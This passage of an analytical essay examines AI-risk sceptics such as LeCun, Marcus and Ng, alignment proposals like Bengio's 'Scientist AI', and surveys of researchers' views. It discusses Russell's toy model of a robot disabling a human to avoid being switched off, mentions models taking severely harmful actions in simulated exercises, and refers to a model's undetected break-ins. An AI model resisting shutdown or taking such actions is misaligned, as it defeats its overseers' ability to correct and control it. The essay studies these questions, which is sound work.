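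Byrnes's criticism shows that the architecture moves the alignment problem into the cost module, where it may or may not be easier to solve. It doesn't show that the design is hopeless, or that it would be worse than a language model. LeCun himself has said that engineers have not begun to solve the safety problem for superintelligent systems, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a safer design is already available.

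### Other routes to a safer system

A safer system might not need a new architecture if better training could make the present kind reliable. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found some encouraging evidence for this in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026). Working with older Claude models, they trained one to give people good advice about ethical dilemmas. Its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas then fell to about zero, even though advising someone else is a different task. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AIs that behave well, also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test raised the test score but did not improve the results of separate audits.

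In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the computations inside models, was more pessimistic. He wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

These two sources conflict less than they seem to. Kutasov and colleagues showed that some kinds of training carry over to new situations, but their direct training failed in the way Lindsey describes. They tested particular models, while Lindsey, who was in a position to see many attempts, was making a general judgement about what usually happens. In Anthropic's investigation of the hacking incidents, more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a test the company had held back from training. But its newer models still took a severely harmful action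 in about 30% of runs of a simulated version of the exercise, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. A reasonable reading is that the right training can generalise, but nobody can yet predict how far a given piece of training will, so a developer can't rely on it to know whether a system is safe before using it somewhere new.

Most companies are trying to build better agents, but Bengio has proposed a "Scientist AI" that would have no goals of its own and take no actions in the world. He and his colleagues described it in a 2025 paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. One part would generate theories to explain what it observes, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving probabilities to show how uncertain it is. People could use it for scientific research or to check an agent's actions. Before the agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability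 that the action would cause harm, and the system would block the action if that probability was too high.

Like LeCun's plan, this one uses a predictive model to check actions before they happen. The main difference is that the component doing the checking has no goals, so it should have no reason to distort its answers. If it can learn to predict what people would regard as harmful, its designers also don't need to write down a complete formula for harm. But it would have to make those predictions accurately in situations unlike any it had learned from, which is much the same difficulty as before. The plan also has a commercial problem. Customers want systems that book flights and write software, so a company that offered only a system that answers questions carefully might lose them to one that sold agents.

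Bengio told Goldman that the work at LawZero had made him "very confident" that people can build AI systems without hidden goals. He has thought about the question for longer than most, but his confidence doesn't prove it can be done, and his team is still researching how. He treats the safer design as a research project that needs funding and testing, while people who say "just don't build it" treat it as an option developers can turn to when a system proves dangerous. Until someone has built and tested such a design, their argument depends on the success of alignment research, even though it makes that research sound unnecessary.

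## Charitable readings of sceptics, and whether they become allies

Sceptics and people worried about AI risk have argued in public for more than a decade, and there are almost word-for-word records of several of their exchanges. These records can show that a particular sceptic conceded a point or later took up safety work, but not how many others would do the same.

The blogger Scott Alexander made an early attempt to read sceptics charitably in *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (2015), a response to news articles that cited Andrew Ng and LeCun as proof that real experts weren't worried. He listed prominent AI researchers who were worried, including Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. He then argued that the sceptics and the worried researchers hardly disagreed about what to do, since both thought that a couple of bright people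 should start on preliminary parts of the problem and that nobody should panic or try to ban AI research.

LeCun supplied some of Alexander's best evidence. LeCun had said that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very far off, "we still need to think about it, design precautionary measures, and establish guidelines." Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, another supposed sceptic, thought that even a small chance of such scenarios justified some time and effort. But LeCun was talking about ethics panels like those that preceded genetic engineering, and such panels are not quite alignment research. Alexander admitted that the camps differed seriously over how quickly to act. He thought this disagreement depended mostly on whether AI might improve too abruptly for anyone to prepare once the danger was visible.

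Alexander's description of sceptics and believers fits 2026 badly. The two camps could agree partly because the request was so small, that a couple of bright people start working on the problem. That work began long ago, and the argument is now about large budgets, mandatory tests and slowing development down. Some believers want a ban, and LeCun has gone from "we still need to think about it" to "zero concerns".

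### The coffee robot, 2019

In 2019 LeCun and Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, published "Don't Fear the Terminator" in *Scientific American*. The article argued, as LeCun later did in TIME, that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. LeCun posted it on Facebook, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the discussion that followed.

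Instrumental convergence is the technical name for Hinton's worry about subgoals, that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones. Russell illustrated it with a toy model in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee, a human might switch it off first, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the human would switch the robot off with probability p. The robot can expect 1 − p if it leaves the human alone and 1 if it presses the button, so pressing gives it a higher expected reward whenever p is above zero, even if it has no hatred or survival instinct.

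LeCun didn't dispute Russell's calculation. He said one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a super-intelligent machine open-ended objectives without safeguards, and rather incompetent to leave no way of adding more safeguards later. He compared Russell's warning to saying that cars without brakes would kill people. He also said that the robot would have no reason to protect itself after delivering the coffee, and that a second machine built only to stop the first would win if it had similar computing power.

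A safeguard in the toy model would be a penalty, c, for pressing the button. Pressing is then worth 1 − c, so the robot presses the button only if p is greater than c. Since p can't exceed 1, any penalty above 1 protects the human, and LeCun is right about a robot with such a penalty.

Zador then suggested that an all-powerful robot wouldn't have to kill anyone, because it could put an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch. Russell replied that researchers are also trying to avoid robots that nobody can switch off. Zador's example unintentionally showed the difficulty, since a penalty for harming people doesn't cover forcefields. That option is therefore worth 1 again, and the designer needs another penalty. Richard Mallah, who also took part, thought there were too many such caveats to write each one into an objective, and that companies had strong incentives to sell AI before getting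 it right. Russell wanted machines that are uncertain about their objectives and so leave alone any part of the world whose value to people is unclear.

LeCun offered his employer, Facebook, as an example of how people correct a bad objective. He said it had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had more recently stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell answered that this supported his own argument, since the company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. I think the example supports both of them, because Facebook did change course, but only after running the system on a large part of humanity.

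The participants changed their positions a little. LeCun granted that "designing good objectives is hard", although he expected it to be much easier for machines than for people, because engineers can change a machine's objectives directly. But he insisted that existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such", which would rule out the accident Russell was worried about. Zador agreed that alignment was important and unsolved, but called killer robots a distraction from more serious issues.

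Bengio, who was moderating, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% probability of fixing alignment, while Russell was not willing to take such an existential risk. Even the optimists' position leaves a case for spending money, because a 0.1% chance of extinction amounts to eight million expected deaths in a population of eight billion. Bengio thought at the time that all this was quite different from the Terminator scenarios in the media, but he wanted more research and said it was "not too early to start thinking about these issues". Four years later he signed the letter asking for a pause.

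Zador's later work is the clearest example of a sceptic contributing to the field. He and 14 co-authors wrote *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli et al., 2024), a long roadmap that concentrates on future AI agents and includes loss of control among the dangers. They assess proposals such as inferring the brain's reward functions and using neuroscientists' methods to examine the inside of AI models. They wrote it partly for AI safety funders. Zador's biography in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) lists "safer, better aligned" AI among his laboratory's aims.

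The Facebook argument may have had nothing to do with Zador co-writing the roadmap, since he already considered alignment unsolved in 2019. Co-writing it doesn't mean he now fears a takeover, but he could help without fearing one. Russell had also been rather rude to him, comparing Zador's reasoning to a denial that two and two make four.

### Three arguments in 2023

After the pause letter came out in March 2023, Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, invited LeCun to discuss it. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, Ng says that "doubling down on AI safety and aligning AI" would be more constructive than a blanket pause, and LeCun replies, "Yeah, I agree."

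LeCun was probably agreeing to more work on present systems, though his agreement, taken alone, would make him an ally. He had just said that making these systems controllable, factual and non-toxic was a real problem. Later in the conversation he called discussions of how to make human-level AI safe "premature" until somebody has a blueprint for it, the argument he soon repeated in Paris using turbojets as an example. Ng's example of progress also concerned present systems. He said that models trained to follow instructions had become much less toxic than their predecessors. But he was more specific than LeCun about what he would support, naming safety research, transparency, auditing and public funding for basic research.

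An audience member asked what would justify a pause. LeCun said a developer should stop deploying a product if a small trial revealed real harm, but that nobody should ban all AI research. He added that harm is "very difficult to identify before it occurs". Ng said governments could make companies shut down their servers, whereas nobody can recall a pathogen. But governments can't shut down something nobody has noticed, and Anthropic took months to notice one of its models' break-ins.

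That spring LeCun also argued on Twitter with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early alignment researcher who expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone unless people stop building it. LeCun compared controlling AI to controlling corporations, which societies do through law. Yudkowsky thought experience with corporations was a poor guide to controlling something smarter than everybody, because he doubted that all of Meta's employees combined would surpass the mathematician John von Neumann in every kind of brilliance. Each also accused the other of harming teenagers. LeCun cited Yudkowsky's frightening predictions, and Yudkowsky cited Facebook.

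Neither man changed his position, but LeCun gave a fuller version of the claim that developers would stop. The worst that could happen, he wrote, was that developers wouldn't find a good way to make such systems safe "and we won't deploy them". In a forum discussion of the exchange, one commenter took this to imply that the risk was zero. Another thought it important to distinguish "there is no threat" from "we will see the threat and stop", because anyone who believes the latter should want good measurements of danger and institutions able to act on them. That seems logically right, though LeCun has not drawn the same conclusion about institutions.

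In June, at the Munk debate in Toronto, Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark defended the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell opposed it. LeCun argued, roughly, that there was no existential risk because people would solve the problem. Some listeners wondered whether he had accepted the risk, since nobody can solve a problem that doesn't exist. On this reading, he agrees that AI is dangerous but thinks the danger will be easy to manage.

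The best reply to this was an analogy. If everyone jumped off a cliff at once, humanity would die out, but nobody calls this an existential risk or wants a field of research to prevent it, because people aren't going to do it. LeCun seems to think of unsafe AI in much the same way. He can agree that it would be catastrophic and still see no need to fund work on preventing it, if he expects engineers to prevent it in the course of their normal work. So his concession helps alignment researchers much less than it seems to.

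### What "you just don't build it" could mean

LeCun's remark in Paris could be read as a design requirement that a system isn't finished until it is safe. This reading fits nearly everything he has said. It is the point of his comparison with brakes. In 2019 he was already saying that autonomous AI would need a trainable part in its objective so that its handlers could teach it to behave. His 2026 complaint about "leaky" sandboxes is also about design. An alignment researcher can accept the requirement without accepting his view that meeting it will be fairly easy.

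It could also be a forecast that developers will see the danger coming and can deal with it then. LeCun calls the work premature and insisted in Seoul that progress is gradual, which supports this reading. But such a forecast would commit him to seeing the work as less premature as AI improves. According to 박, LeCun answered in Seoul that present AI only reproduces accumulated human knowledge, except in mathematics and software development. That answer is consistent with the forecast, but the exception is large, because AI developers spend much of their time writing software.

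LeCun's answer to the audience in 2023 is harder to reconcile with the forecast. If harm is very difficult to identify before it occurs, developers usually won't recognise that a system is unsafe in time to decide against building it. They will build it, try it on a small scale, and correct whatever goes wrong. That is a reasonable way to develop products whose first failures are small, and it is how he described the history of cars and aircraft.

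The remaining possibility is that the remark was a promise. "We won't deploy them" sounds like one, but LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist, not its chief executive, and he couldn't speak for its competitors. He has also opposed measures that would hold developers to such a promise before a product exists. In the talk with Ng, he supported regulating products that endanger the public, as governments do with drugs and aircraft, but not regulating research and development. In Seoul, he argued against the slowdown that Amodei and Altman had raised. Now that he has his own company, he could make a real promise on its behalf by saying which test results would stop a project.

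The design requirement is the best supported of the three readings. The forecast fairly describes why he isn't worried, and I would give the promise little weight.

### Who is an ally, and on what

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, takes most AI risks other than extinction seriously. He told an interviewer that he was "not personally that concerned about extinction risk, at least for now", but that people were building AI systems without very good control over them (Taipei Times, 2023). In slides for a presentation at the IMF, he proposed a national AI agency in each country, an international agency, government-backed audits, and an approval process like the one for new drugs before AI is widely deployed.

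Such a process would turn the stopping claim into law, since a developer who couldn't show that a product was safe would not be allowed to sell it. LeCun's comparison with drugs also suggests such a rule. But rules about products would not have prevented the break-ins of 2026.

After Coxon told the broadcaster Anderson Cooper that humanity might not survive five more years, Marcus (2026) responded in September with *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. Marcus defends Coxon against personal attacks and credits him with revealing what people inside the companies think. His main objection is that nobody has explained convincingly how a superintelligent machine, even a hostile one, would kill every human. This is a good objection to confident predictions of extinction but a weak one to worries about control, because an AI could do terrible harm and leave most people alive.

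Marcus also attacks what he calls "Doomer" talk, saying that it has attracted perhaps a billion dollars in funding, that none of the safety work this funded has produced a demonstrated solution to the core problem, and that each new alarm brings the leading AI companies billions more from investors. He may be right that some investors take "dangerous" to mean "powerful". But he offers no evidence that the alarms caused the investment, and the companies also had paying customers. The lack of a solution could equally be a reason to spend more on safety work, or to fund different research.

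Gary Marcus still calls for rules on AI as strongly as before. In October he warned that AI would cost lives and that self-regulation was not enough (Moriarty, 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*).

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to spread gradually, much as electricity and the internet did. They set out this view in their April 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*. The same month, another group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon far surpasses people. Some members of the two camps met at a workshop that July, spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find none.

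*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* appeared in Asterisk that November. Its five writers, who had each co-written one of the two earlier works, agreed that alignment is unsolved and that it is important to invest in research on it, including interpretability and scalable oversight (supervising AI on work that people can't easily check). They wanted independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers and legal safe harbours for outside researchers. They also thought people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and give none of them enough power to cause a catastrophe. This is close to what Alexander thought he saw in 2015, but here both sides signed a written statement.

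The table below compares what each of these sceptics has asked for or said in public. It can't show what their audiences then did.

| | Money for research | People entering the field | Rules | Public approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Agreed that more safety work is better than a pause, but calls work on human-level AI premature | Disparages many who work in it, while developing a safer design himself | Supports rules for products, opposes rules for research | Tells people the fears are unfounded |
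| Ng | Supports public funding | No clear position | Supports audits and transparency, opposes a legal pause | Praises safety work, calls talk of AI escaping hype |
| Marcus | Doubts that past funding achieved much | Critical of the existing field | Strongly supports them | Stresses real harms, rejects extinction forecasts |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Support it | Want legal protection for independent researchers | Support audits, transparency and reporting | Call alignment unsolved without predicting catastrophe |

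Narayanan and Kapoor are allies in nearly every respect, and Ng is an ally on funding. Marcus is an ally mainly on regulation, although an approval process like the one for drugs would probably also create demand for alignment research, because companies would need evidence to show the regulator. LeCun is the hardest to classify. His technical work might help, but he could put students off the field with remarks like the one he made to Forlini, that effective altruists in AI companies suffer from "paranoia" and make poor decisions because of it.

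### The case for charity, and its limits

Charitable readings of sceptics are often more accurate. The claim that LeCun thinks AI needs no safeguards is false, and anyone who makes it will lose the argument as soon as he compares safeguards to brakes. Charitable readings also help people find work they can share. Zador could study how brains might inform safer AI without first settling with Russell whether a robot would kill someone to fetch coffee.

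People also hope that reading sceptics charitably will make the debate less tribal. A quarrel on an online forum illustrates their concern. One commenter accused LeCun and Marc Andreessen, an investor on Meta's board, of waging an "infowar" against AI safety to help Meta compete with OpenAI and others. The commenter warned that detailed rebuttals would only prompt more counterarguments designed to impress policymakers. Someone else objected that the two men were just saying what they believed, that the arguments for AI risk were wrong, and that talk of an infowar would make people miss legitimate criticism. A third participant thought the label was mostly wrong for LeCun but still wanted people to be able to raise the question, since companies do sometimes run such campaigns.

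The third position is the most sensible. LeCun had a financial interest in Meta's success, and it is fair to say so. But he was making similar arguments in 2015, long before Meta was competing to sell language models, and he has kept making them since he left, if anything more bluntly. This suggests that he believes what he says, although he now has a company of his own to promote. To show an infowar, his accusers would need evidence of coordination, such as instructions from Meta, rather than a list of his opinions.

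Whether charity reduces hostility is less clear. In another discussion, some people feared that contradicting LeCun too strongly would alienate him. One commenter guessed that pressure would make him think harder and perhaps change his mind, while another guessed that he would only find cleverer reasons for his existing view. Nobody had evidence, and Zador's case doesn't settle the question, since he took up safety research after an argument that was not especially charitable.

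A charitable reading of LeCun's own views shouldn't extend to his claims about what other people believe. Two of these are inaccurate even on a generous interpretation. In 2023 he told the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that he thought neither Bengio nor Hinton believed AI would kill everyone with any significant probability. Aaronson pointed out that Bengio had signed the pause letter and that Hinton had called such an outcome "not inconceivable". LeCun also said that the people terrified of human-level AI are rarely the ones who build AI models. On a forum for effective altruists, jai replied that both researchers who shared his Turing Award and the heads of three leading AI companies had expressed serious concern.

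Generous readers can also credit people with views they would reject. LeCun would presumably be annoyed to be described as accepting existential risk but being optimistic about solving it. If alignment researchers told a minister that even LeCun supports their work, LeCun could contradict them the next day, and they would look dishonest.

The more serious problem is that charity can hide disagreement about urgency, which affects how much money people would spend and how soon. The common-ground text openly says that Narayanan and Kapoor consider alignment helpful but expect other ways of controlling AI to manage much of the danger, while the *AI 2027* team considers alignment essential because they expect those other controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* calls its biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor "paradigmatic",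 because it expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* has a section on why a middle ground is hard to find. A government could take the shared advice to invest in alignment research and still not know whether to fund a few university grants or treat the problem as an emergency.

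## Surveys and interviews of AI researchers

LeCun and his critics also disagree about what other researchers believe. In May 2023 he wrote on Twitter that almost everyone thought it was possible to make superhuman AI safe, and that almost nobody thought an imperfect attempt would bring doom. Critics replied that he was misrepresenting a field in which most experts saw a decent chance of extreme danger. Surveys can test both claims fairly well, but they are much less useful for showing whether people like LeCun shape their colleagues' opinions or only express them.

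The survey data are older than their publication dates. The largest survey came out in March 2026, but its respondents answered in the summer of 2024. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, also surveyed researchers in 2024, and in 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026), a study of 241 language models, still used answers from 2023 as its benchmark for human experts. No large survey taken since the break-ins of 2026 seems to have been published.

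### Whether the field agrees with LeCun

The best recent evidence for LeCun's view comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), who emailed 99,516 people who had published AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses. Only 3.4% of answers to the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" concerned existential risk and 4.0% concerned alignment or control, while 10.6% concerned malicious use. Overall, 87% of the researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

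Karanam's article about the same survey, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, concluded, "Our survey suggests not". That conclusion is too strong because the survey asked for people's greatest worry, which doesn't reveal their other worries. Someone who thinks AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction might still name fraud or unemployment. The categories also divide related fears. Adding the answers about human disempowerment, very advanced AI and unspecified safety problems brings the total to at most 12%, which is still only about half the share who mentioned some kind of harmful or careless use.

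*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey by AI Impacts of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading venues. One question asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Two similar questions had medians of 5% and 10%. Depending on the wording, between 41% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. Yet 68% thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones.

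Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggests that the AI Impacts survey may have been biased toward alarm. O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts treated researchers as forecasters and has a particular interest in existential risk. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* raises the related objection that survey respondents who give a probability when asked may not hold any stable belief about the outcome.

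The survey's own results give that objection some support. Respondents put a 50% chance on machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance on machines being able to do every occupation only by 2116. These are nearly the same event, so the 69-year difference suggests that many respondents didn't have a settled forecast. The extinction estimates varied much less with the wording. They are poor measurements of the danger, but they show that most respondents were unwilling to call it negligible.

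Worried researchers might also have been more willing to take part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers this concern well. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", AI Impacts paid people to respond, and about 15% of those invited did. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%, so committed campaigners can't have produced the result.

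The newer survey had a lower response rate. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, but this matches the share of invitees who started the survey. The responses they analysed came from about 4% of those invited. They also warn that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to answer.

Self-selection can have a large effect. The organisers of a public event on existential risk at Harvard asked their audience a slightly altered version of AI Impacts' question, and the mean answer before the event was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean.

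LeCun is right that few AI researchers expect doom and that most worry more about other things. But *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) describes his own estimate of the danger as effectively zero, while 58% of AI Impacts' respondents thought extremely bad outcomes were at least 5% likely. His critics are right that he doesn't speak for the field on this, though they exaggerate how alarmed researchers are. In 2023, the typical researcher thought advanced AI would probably turn out well but might be catastrophic.

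### Doubting the danger but wanting the research

AI Impacts also asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, and 70% of respondents said more than it does now, up from 49% in 2016. But 55% of those who answered another question said that people's concerns about future AI risks were, to a large extent or almost entirely, due to misunderstandings of AI research. AI Impacts assigned the questions to respondents at random. If both groups represent the field, at least a quarter of researchers would hold both views, because 55% and 70% add up to 125%.

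Two smaller surveys show the same pattern. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* reports a 2022 survey of people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. The survey included questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most of what human minds can. Field surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning.

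Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers with papers at the NeurIPS conference, along with about 100 doctoral students and about 20 LinkedIn contacts. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked on AI safety. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey.

| Survey | Doubt about the danger | Support for attention to it | Smallest possible share with both views |
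|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | 55% say concerns are largely misunderstandings | 70% want safety research prioritised more | 25% |
| Field | 43% say people generally overstate catastrophic risks | 77% say technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 20% |
| *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* | 64% disagree that an AI catastrophe as bad as nuclear war is plausible this century | 58% say AGI's development, benefits and risks should be a significant priority | 22% |

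The actual overlaps could be much larger. Only 17% of Field's respondents agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. So a public figure who dismisses AI risk could persuade many researchers that the danger is small without turning them against safety research.

This support may be rather shallow, however. Researchers can say that society should prioritise safety research more without giving anything up, and AI Impacts defined such research broadly enough to include a lot besides alignment. It also described Russell's argument that an advanced AI will give you "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Of those asked about it, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they didn't generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems, which is fairly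 close to LeCun's view that the work is premature.

By researchers' forecasts, though, alignment research was becoming less premature. In AI Impacts' surveys, the forecast date for machines having a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 in little more than a year. In Field's sample, 42% still agreed that AGI was "too far away to be worth worrying about".

### Does unfamiliarity explain the sceptics?

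Field suspected that many experts doubt the danger because they haven't encountered the arguments, and asked how well respondents knew four terms from alignment research. A third had never heard of the alignment problem or had only heard of it. That share was 58% for scalable oversight, 63% for instrumental convergence, and 77% for coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed. Field states in the abstract that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

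Specialised terms are often unfamiliar to people outside the specialty. In the same survey, 41% of respondents knew equally little about Markov random fields, a mainstream machine learning technique. People can also understand an idea without knowing its name. Half of the respondents agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts.

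Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to say that people overstate catastrophic risks. But the correlation was only −0.23 (95% confidence interval about −0.40 to −0.05, with 111 respondents), so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers. Field also found that 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others. Only about a quarter of the sample knew the term, so the 15% amounts to three or four people.

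Learning about alignment might make people more worried, but worried people are also more likely to read about it. Working in the field could also make people both more knowledgeable and more worried. The safety researchers in Field's sample knew these terms better than the others and were much less likely to think people overstate the risks, averaging 1.57 on a five-point scale of agreement, against 3.27 for academics. Their averages on all nine statements are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests there were only seven of them. These seven could account for much of the correlation, so it would be worth recalculating it without them.

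Other evidence for Field's explanation is weak. In the AI Impacts survey, people who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median estimate of extinction risk as everybody else. Vael Gates, who interviewed 97 AI researchers in 2022, found that those who had already heard of AI safety or alignment were somewhat more sympathetic to the arguments. But a reader of *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* commented that many of the interviewees knew the arguments well and had nuanced views. Unfamiliarity also can't explain LeCun's views, since he debated instrumental convergence with Russell in 2019.

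Field also describes two worldviews among the experts. Experts who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can switch them off, and that others exaggerate the danger. They also tend to want AGI sooner. Those who see AI as an uncontrollable agent expect it to develop drives for self-preservation and think researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

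These beliefs tend to go together, but Field linked any two with a correlation of at least 0.25, which isn't strong. The experts didn't divide neatly into two camps either. Their average response to the statement that future AIs will be tools without their own goals was 3.06 out of 5, almost exactly neutral. About a third of the sample shared LeCun's confidence in an off switch.

In the larger survey, O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers who considered AGI inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5%, against 1% of those who didn't). The same group was more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. The researchers who gave these two answers may not be the same people, but the result is another reason to doubt a simple division between those who believe in powerful AI and fear it and those who do neither.

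### When researchers hear the arguments

A correlation can't show whether learning about alignment changes minds, so Field also ran a small experiment. Respondents rated nine statements about AI, read a short passage, and rated the statements again. A computer randomly assigned each person one of four texts:

- an excerpt from Russell's *Myths and Moonshine*, which summarises the case for worrying about alignment
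- an excerpt from Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a well-known warning that is mostly about other technologies
- an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which describes a vivid near-future scenario
- a WIRED article about blocking malicious uses of AI, which mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk and served as the neutral comparison.

After reading the texts, respondents were slightly more inclined to think that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and slightly less inclined to think that people overstate them. Neither change was statistically significant, and Field found no significant difference between the texts. Field calls the shifts minor and shows them in a chart, but does not state effect sizes or confidence intervals. Respondents found Russell's excerpt the most convincing.

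Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. Ratings of the statement that people overstate the risks had a standard deviation of 1.19 points, so a comparison of two groups' ratings after reading would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 0.7 points. By comparison, academics and industry researchers differed by only 0.3 points on that statement. Comparing how much each person's ratings changed would be more precise, but the test could still easily have missed a useful effect.

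Field suggests that the small changes reflect robust worldviews and perhaps defensiveness. That is possible, but the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect. It also didn't directly test LeCun's influence, because none of the four texts dismissed AI risk.

Gates had much longer to make the case, in interviews that lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Of the 97 researchers, 92 came from a pool of people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, another leading conference. Gates argued that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that they will have an incentive to avoid being shut off. Shermohammed and Gates's (2023) quantitative analysis of the interviews found that researchers were split on both arguments.

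Many of the objections resembled LeCun's. Interviewees said that developers would solve alignment in the normal course of their work, that they would test systems before releasing them, or that nobody would design an objective that caused the problem. Some said that perfect alignment wasn't necessary, or that humans have alignment problems too. Seventeen interviewees were more concerned about people misusing AI.

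Some interviewees revised their views as they talked. Thirty said at some point that AGI would never happen, but nine of them later estimated when it might. Gates contacted 86 interviewees again five or six months later, and 82 replied. Of those, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% (roughly 12 people) said it had led them to do something new at work.

This is more encouraging than Field's result, but the evidence is weaker in some ways. Gates had no comparison group, and people may have wanted to please an interviewer they had liked. Gates also didn't ask in which direction their beliefs had changed, so some may have become more confident in their objections.

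Gates asked some interviewees whether they would work on alignment, and 13 of the 55 who answered were potentially interested. That probably overstates interest in the whole group, because Gates was less likely to ask people who had rejected the arguments. Almost all of the 13 wanted to learn more first, or needed a specific research question or some incentive. Gates reports in *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* that none of the people who later did something new at work had expressed interest during the interview. Surveys that ask researchers whether they would join the field may therefore be poor predictors of who will.

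### Do dismissals keep people out of the field?

The interviews took place more than a year before LeCun's remark in Paris, so the remark can't be the source of these objections. His earlier statements could be, since he had been making similar arguments since at least 2015. Researchers could also have thought of the objections independently, because "we'll test it first" is a natural response from anyone who builds software.

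AI Impacts' surveys of 2022 and 2023 come closest to a before-and-after comparison, because ChatGPT, the pause letter, the executives' statement on extinction and LeCun's most quoted dismissals all came between them. The share of respondents who wanted more priority for safety research hardly changed, from 68% to 70%. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%, although the mean fell from 14% to 9%. The effects of the warnings and dismissals might have cancelled out. AI Impacts also invited authors from six venues in 2023 instead of two, though it found that the new respondents had similar opinions to the old ones. These figures suggest that researchers' fear can decrease without reducing their support for safety research.

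Dismissals might also work indirectly. A doctoral student who privately takes alignment seriously might avoid it because she thinks her colleagues would laugh. The NLP survey's method could test for this, since respondents also guessed how their peers would answer. They guessed that 47% would agree that scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in their field, but only 17% did. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* suggests that the popular discussion of scaling may not have reflected the community's views.

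However, respondents guessed fairly accurately what the community thought about whether AGI should be a priority. They knew it was divided, so the most outspoken people had apparently not misled them about this. The survey was done in 2022, before the dispute became so public, and it didn't ask specifically about alignment research. Nobody seems to have repeated it since with questions about alignment.

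To test whether a leader's dismissal keeps people out of alignment research, an experimenter could randomly assign students to read a dismissal by LeCun, the same words from an unknown researcher, or something unrelated. The experimenter would then need to track what the students did over the next year, such as whether they applied for an alignment fellowship or chose a safety project. Without an experiment, researchers could compare fellowship applications from LeCun's own university or former laboratory with those from similar places, before and after his best-known remarks. There appears to be no published study of either kind.

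The closest evidence available is the reasons Gates's interviewees gave for staying away from alignment research. They commonly said that they had other priorities or skills, that they weren't at the forefront of such work, or that they would need to see examples of the danger in current systems. Shermohammed and Gates don't list a famous scientist's opinion among the common reasons, though people don't always know what has influenced them. But many interviewees believed that "other people are on top of this", meaning that companies, governments or society in general would keep AI under control. The stopping claim could easily encourage that belief, but the interviews don't show where anyone got it.

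## Controlled experiments on messages about AI risk

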